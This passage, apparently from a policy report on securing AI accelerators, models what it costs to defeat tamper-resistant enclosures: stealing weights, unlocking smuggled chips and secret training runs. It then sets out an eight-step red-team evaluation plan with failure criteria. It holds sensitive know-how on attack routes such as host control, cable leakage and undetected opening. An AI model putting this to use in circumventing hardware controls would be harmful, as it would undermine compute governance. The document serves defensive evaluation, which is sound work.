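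| Stealing one model's weights | 1 | $1.01 million | Deters a technician or a small criminal group, but not a state or a rival for whom the model is worth $100 million |
| Reselling a smuggled batch | 100 | $2 million | Adds $20,000 per accelerator, 40% of its price; deters most resellers |
| Training a forbidden model in secret | 10,000 | $101 million | Uses about a tenth of a $1 billion budget; probably doesn't deter |
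| Freeing a state's whole stock after it leaves a treaty | 1,000,000 | About $10 billion | Large, but only a fifth of the hardware's price; more likely to delay than to deter |

The 10,000 accelerators are worth $500 million, and an owner who cannot otherwise use them would pay about another 20%, or $101 million, to unlock them. Cost alone would deter that owner only if the attack cost about as much per device as an unprotected accelerator on the black market.

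Permanent disablement can get much closer to that level, because failed attempts ruin hardware. If an attack succeeds with probability *s* and each failure destroys an accelerator worth *V*, the average extra cost per working accelerator is (*m* + (1 − *s*)*V*)/*s*. This is about $16,700 at a 90% success rate and $70,000 at a 50% success rate. At the lower rate, 10,000 working accelerators would cost about $700 million on top of their original price, and the attacker would have to start with 20,000. An evaluator should therefore measure the success rate as carefully as the cost of each attempt.

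Two enclosures can also cost the same to defeat at one scale and very different amounts at another. Suppose working out how to defeat a second enclosure costs $100 million, and each device then costs only $100 to defeat. Defeating 10,000 devices costs $101 million, as in the first example, but defeating one costs 100 times as much as it did there. The second enclosure is therefore far better at protecting a model's weights, but it is no better at preventing a training run on 10,000 devices and worse at preventing a larger one.

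The attack cost per accelerator also depends on how many accelerators each enclosure holds. If the first enclosure held eight accelerators and still cost $10,000 to open, freeing 10,000 accelerators would cost only $13.5 million. Vendors should quote attack costs per accelerator, or a larger enclosure will look stronger than it is.

The time an attack takes can deter an attacker even when the cost does not. If defeating the enclosures on 10,000 accelerators took a year, hardware that stays useful for three years would lose a third of its useful life. The delay would also give other countries time to respond, if they knew about the attack.

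### An evaluation plan

The buyer can't get these figures for a new enclosure from published attack scores or FIPS 140 levels, and so has to pay for the measurements. The plan below assumes an enclosure for eight accelerators. The sample sizes and budgets are suggestions.

1. Write down the claim before testing starts. For secrecy, it should give the minimum cost of stealing weights from one unit. For limits on future use, it should give the minimum cost per working accelerator when an attacker needs 10,000. Both should state how many practice units the attacker has.

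2. Open the design to reviewers. Give them the drawings, firmware source code, sensor thresholds and a short document that traces every secret across every boundary. They should try to defeat the command set on paper first, and then on a working unit. Clayton and Bond found a second instance of one flaw only because they carried out their attack for real.

3. Set aside 40 enclosures to destroy. Teams could use ten to learn on and 20 to repeat their best attack, and keep ten for retesting after repairs. At $8,000 to $80,000 each, the enclosures would cost $320,000 to $3.2 million. Only a few need working accelerators, running at full load. The buyer should obtain some through an ordinary customer, so that the vendor can't pick the best units.

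4. Hire at least three teams that do not depend on the vendor for future work. Three teams of five people, working for six months at $400,000 per person-year, would cost $3 million. The buyer should choose and pay them, and let them publish once the vendor has had time to fix the faults.

5. Offer a reward to everyone else. Drimer and colleagues proposed $10,000 or $100,000 per vulnerability, depending on the level of the evaluation. They wanted the bodies that license laboratories to pay it, so that careless testing would cost the regulators money. Secrets worth more than a bank card's PIN would justify a larger reward.

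6. Score development and repetition separately. Each team should record its hours, equipment, ruined samples and success rate, and then hand its method to a less expert group. If that group can repeat the attack, the cost per device will fall quickly at scale.

7. Attack the routes round the barrier with the same effort. One team should start with control of the host server, another should measure what leaks through the cables, and a third should play an insider with one signing key. Independent inspectors should cut up random production units and compare them with the drawings.

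8. Run the false-alarm trial with the same thresholds. Otherwise a vendor could pass the attack tests with sensitive settings and the false-alarm trial with tolerant ones. All 300 machine-years of the trial should run at the settings that the attack teams faced, with every alarm logged.

If no team gets in, the buyer learns only a lower limit on the cost of an attack. If three teams each spend $1 million and fail, the attack probably costs more than that for people of similar skill, but the buyer still does not know what a state could do with 1,000 experts. Even after 20 failed attempts with one method, that method's success rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, which is too high if a single success would expose the weights.

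Any of these results should count as failure:

- A team recovers a usable key or usable weights from a unit for less than the claimed cost, by any route.
- A team gets opened accelerators computing again for less than the claimed cost per accelerator, after counting the ones it ruined. This applies only to an enclosure that limits future use.
- A secret from one unit helps to open or impersonate another.
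- One person can sign new firmware, issue a licence or suspend the destructive response.
- A team opens and closes a unit so well that trained inspectors miss it and the unit still attests that it is intact.
- With the mains power disconnected, the response leaves readable data in the HBM.
- The false-alarm rate exceeds the claim at the thresholds that the attack teams faced.
- The vendor changes the design after the tests and will not supply new samples.
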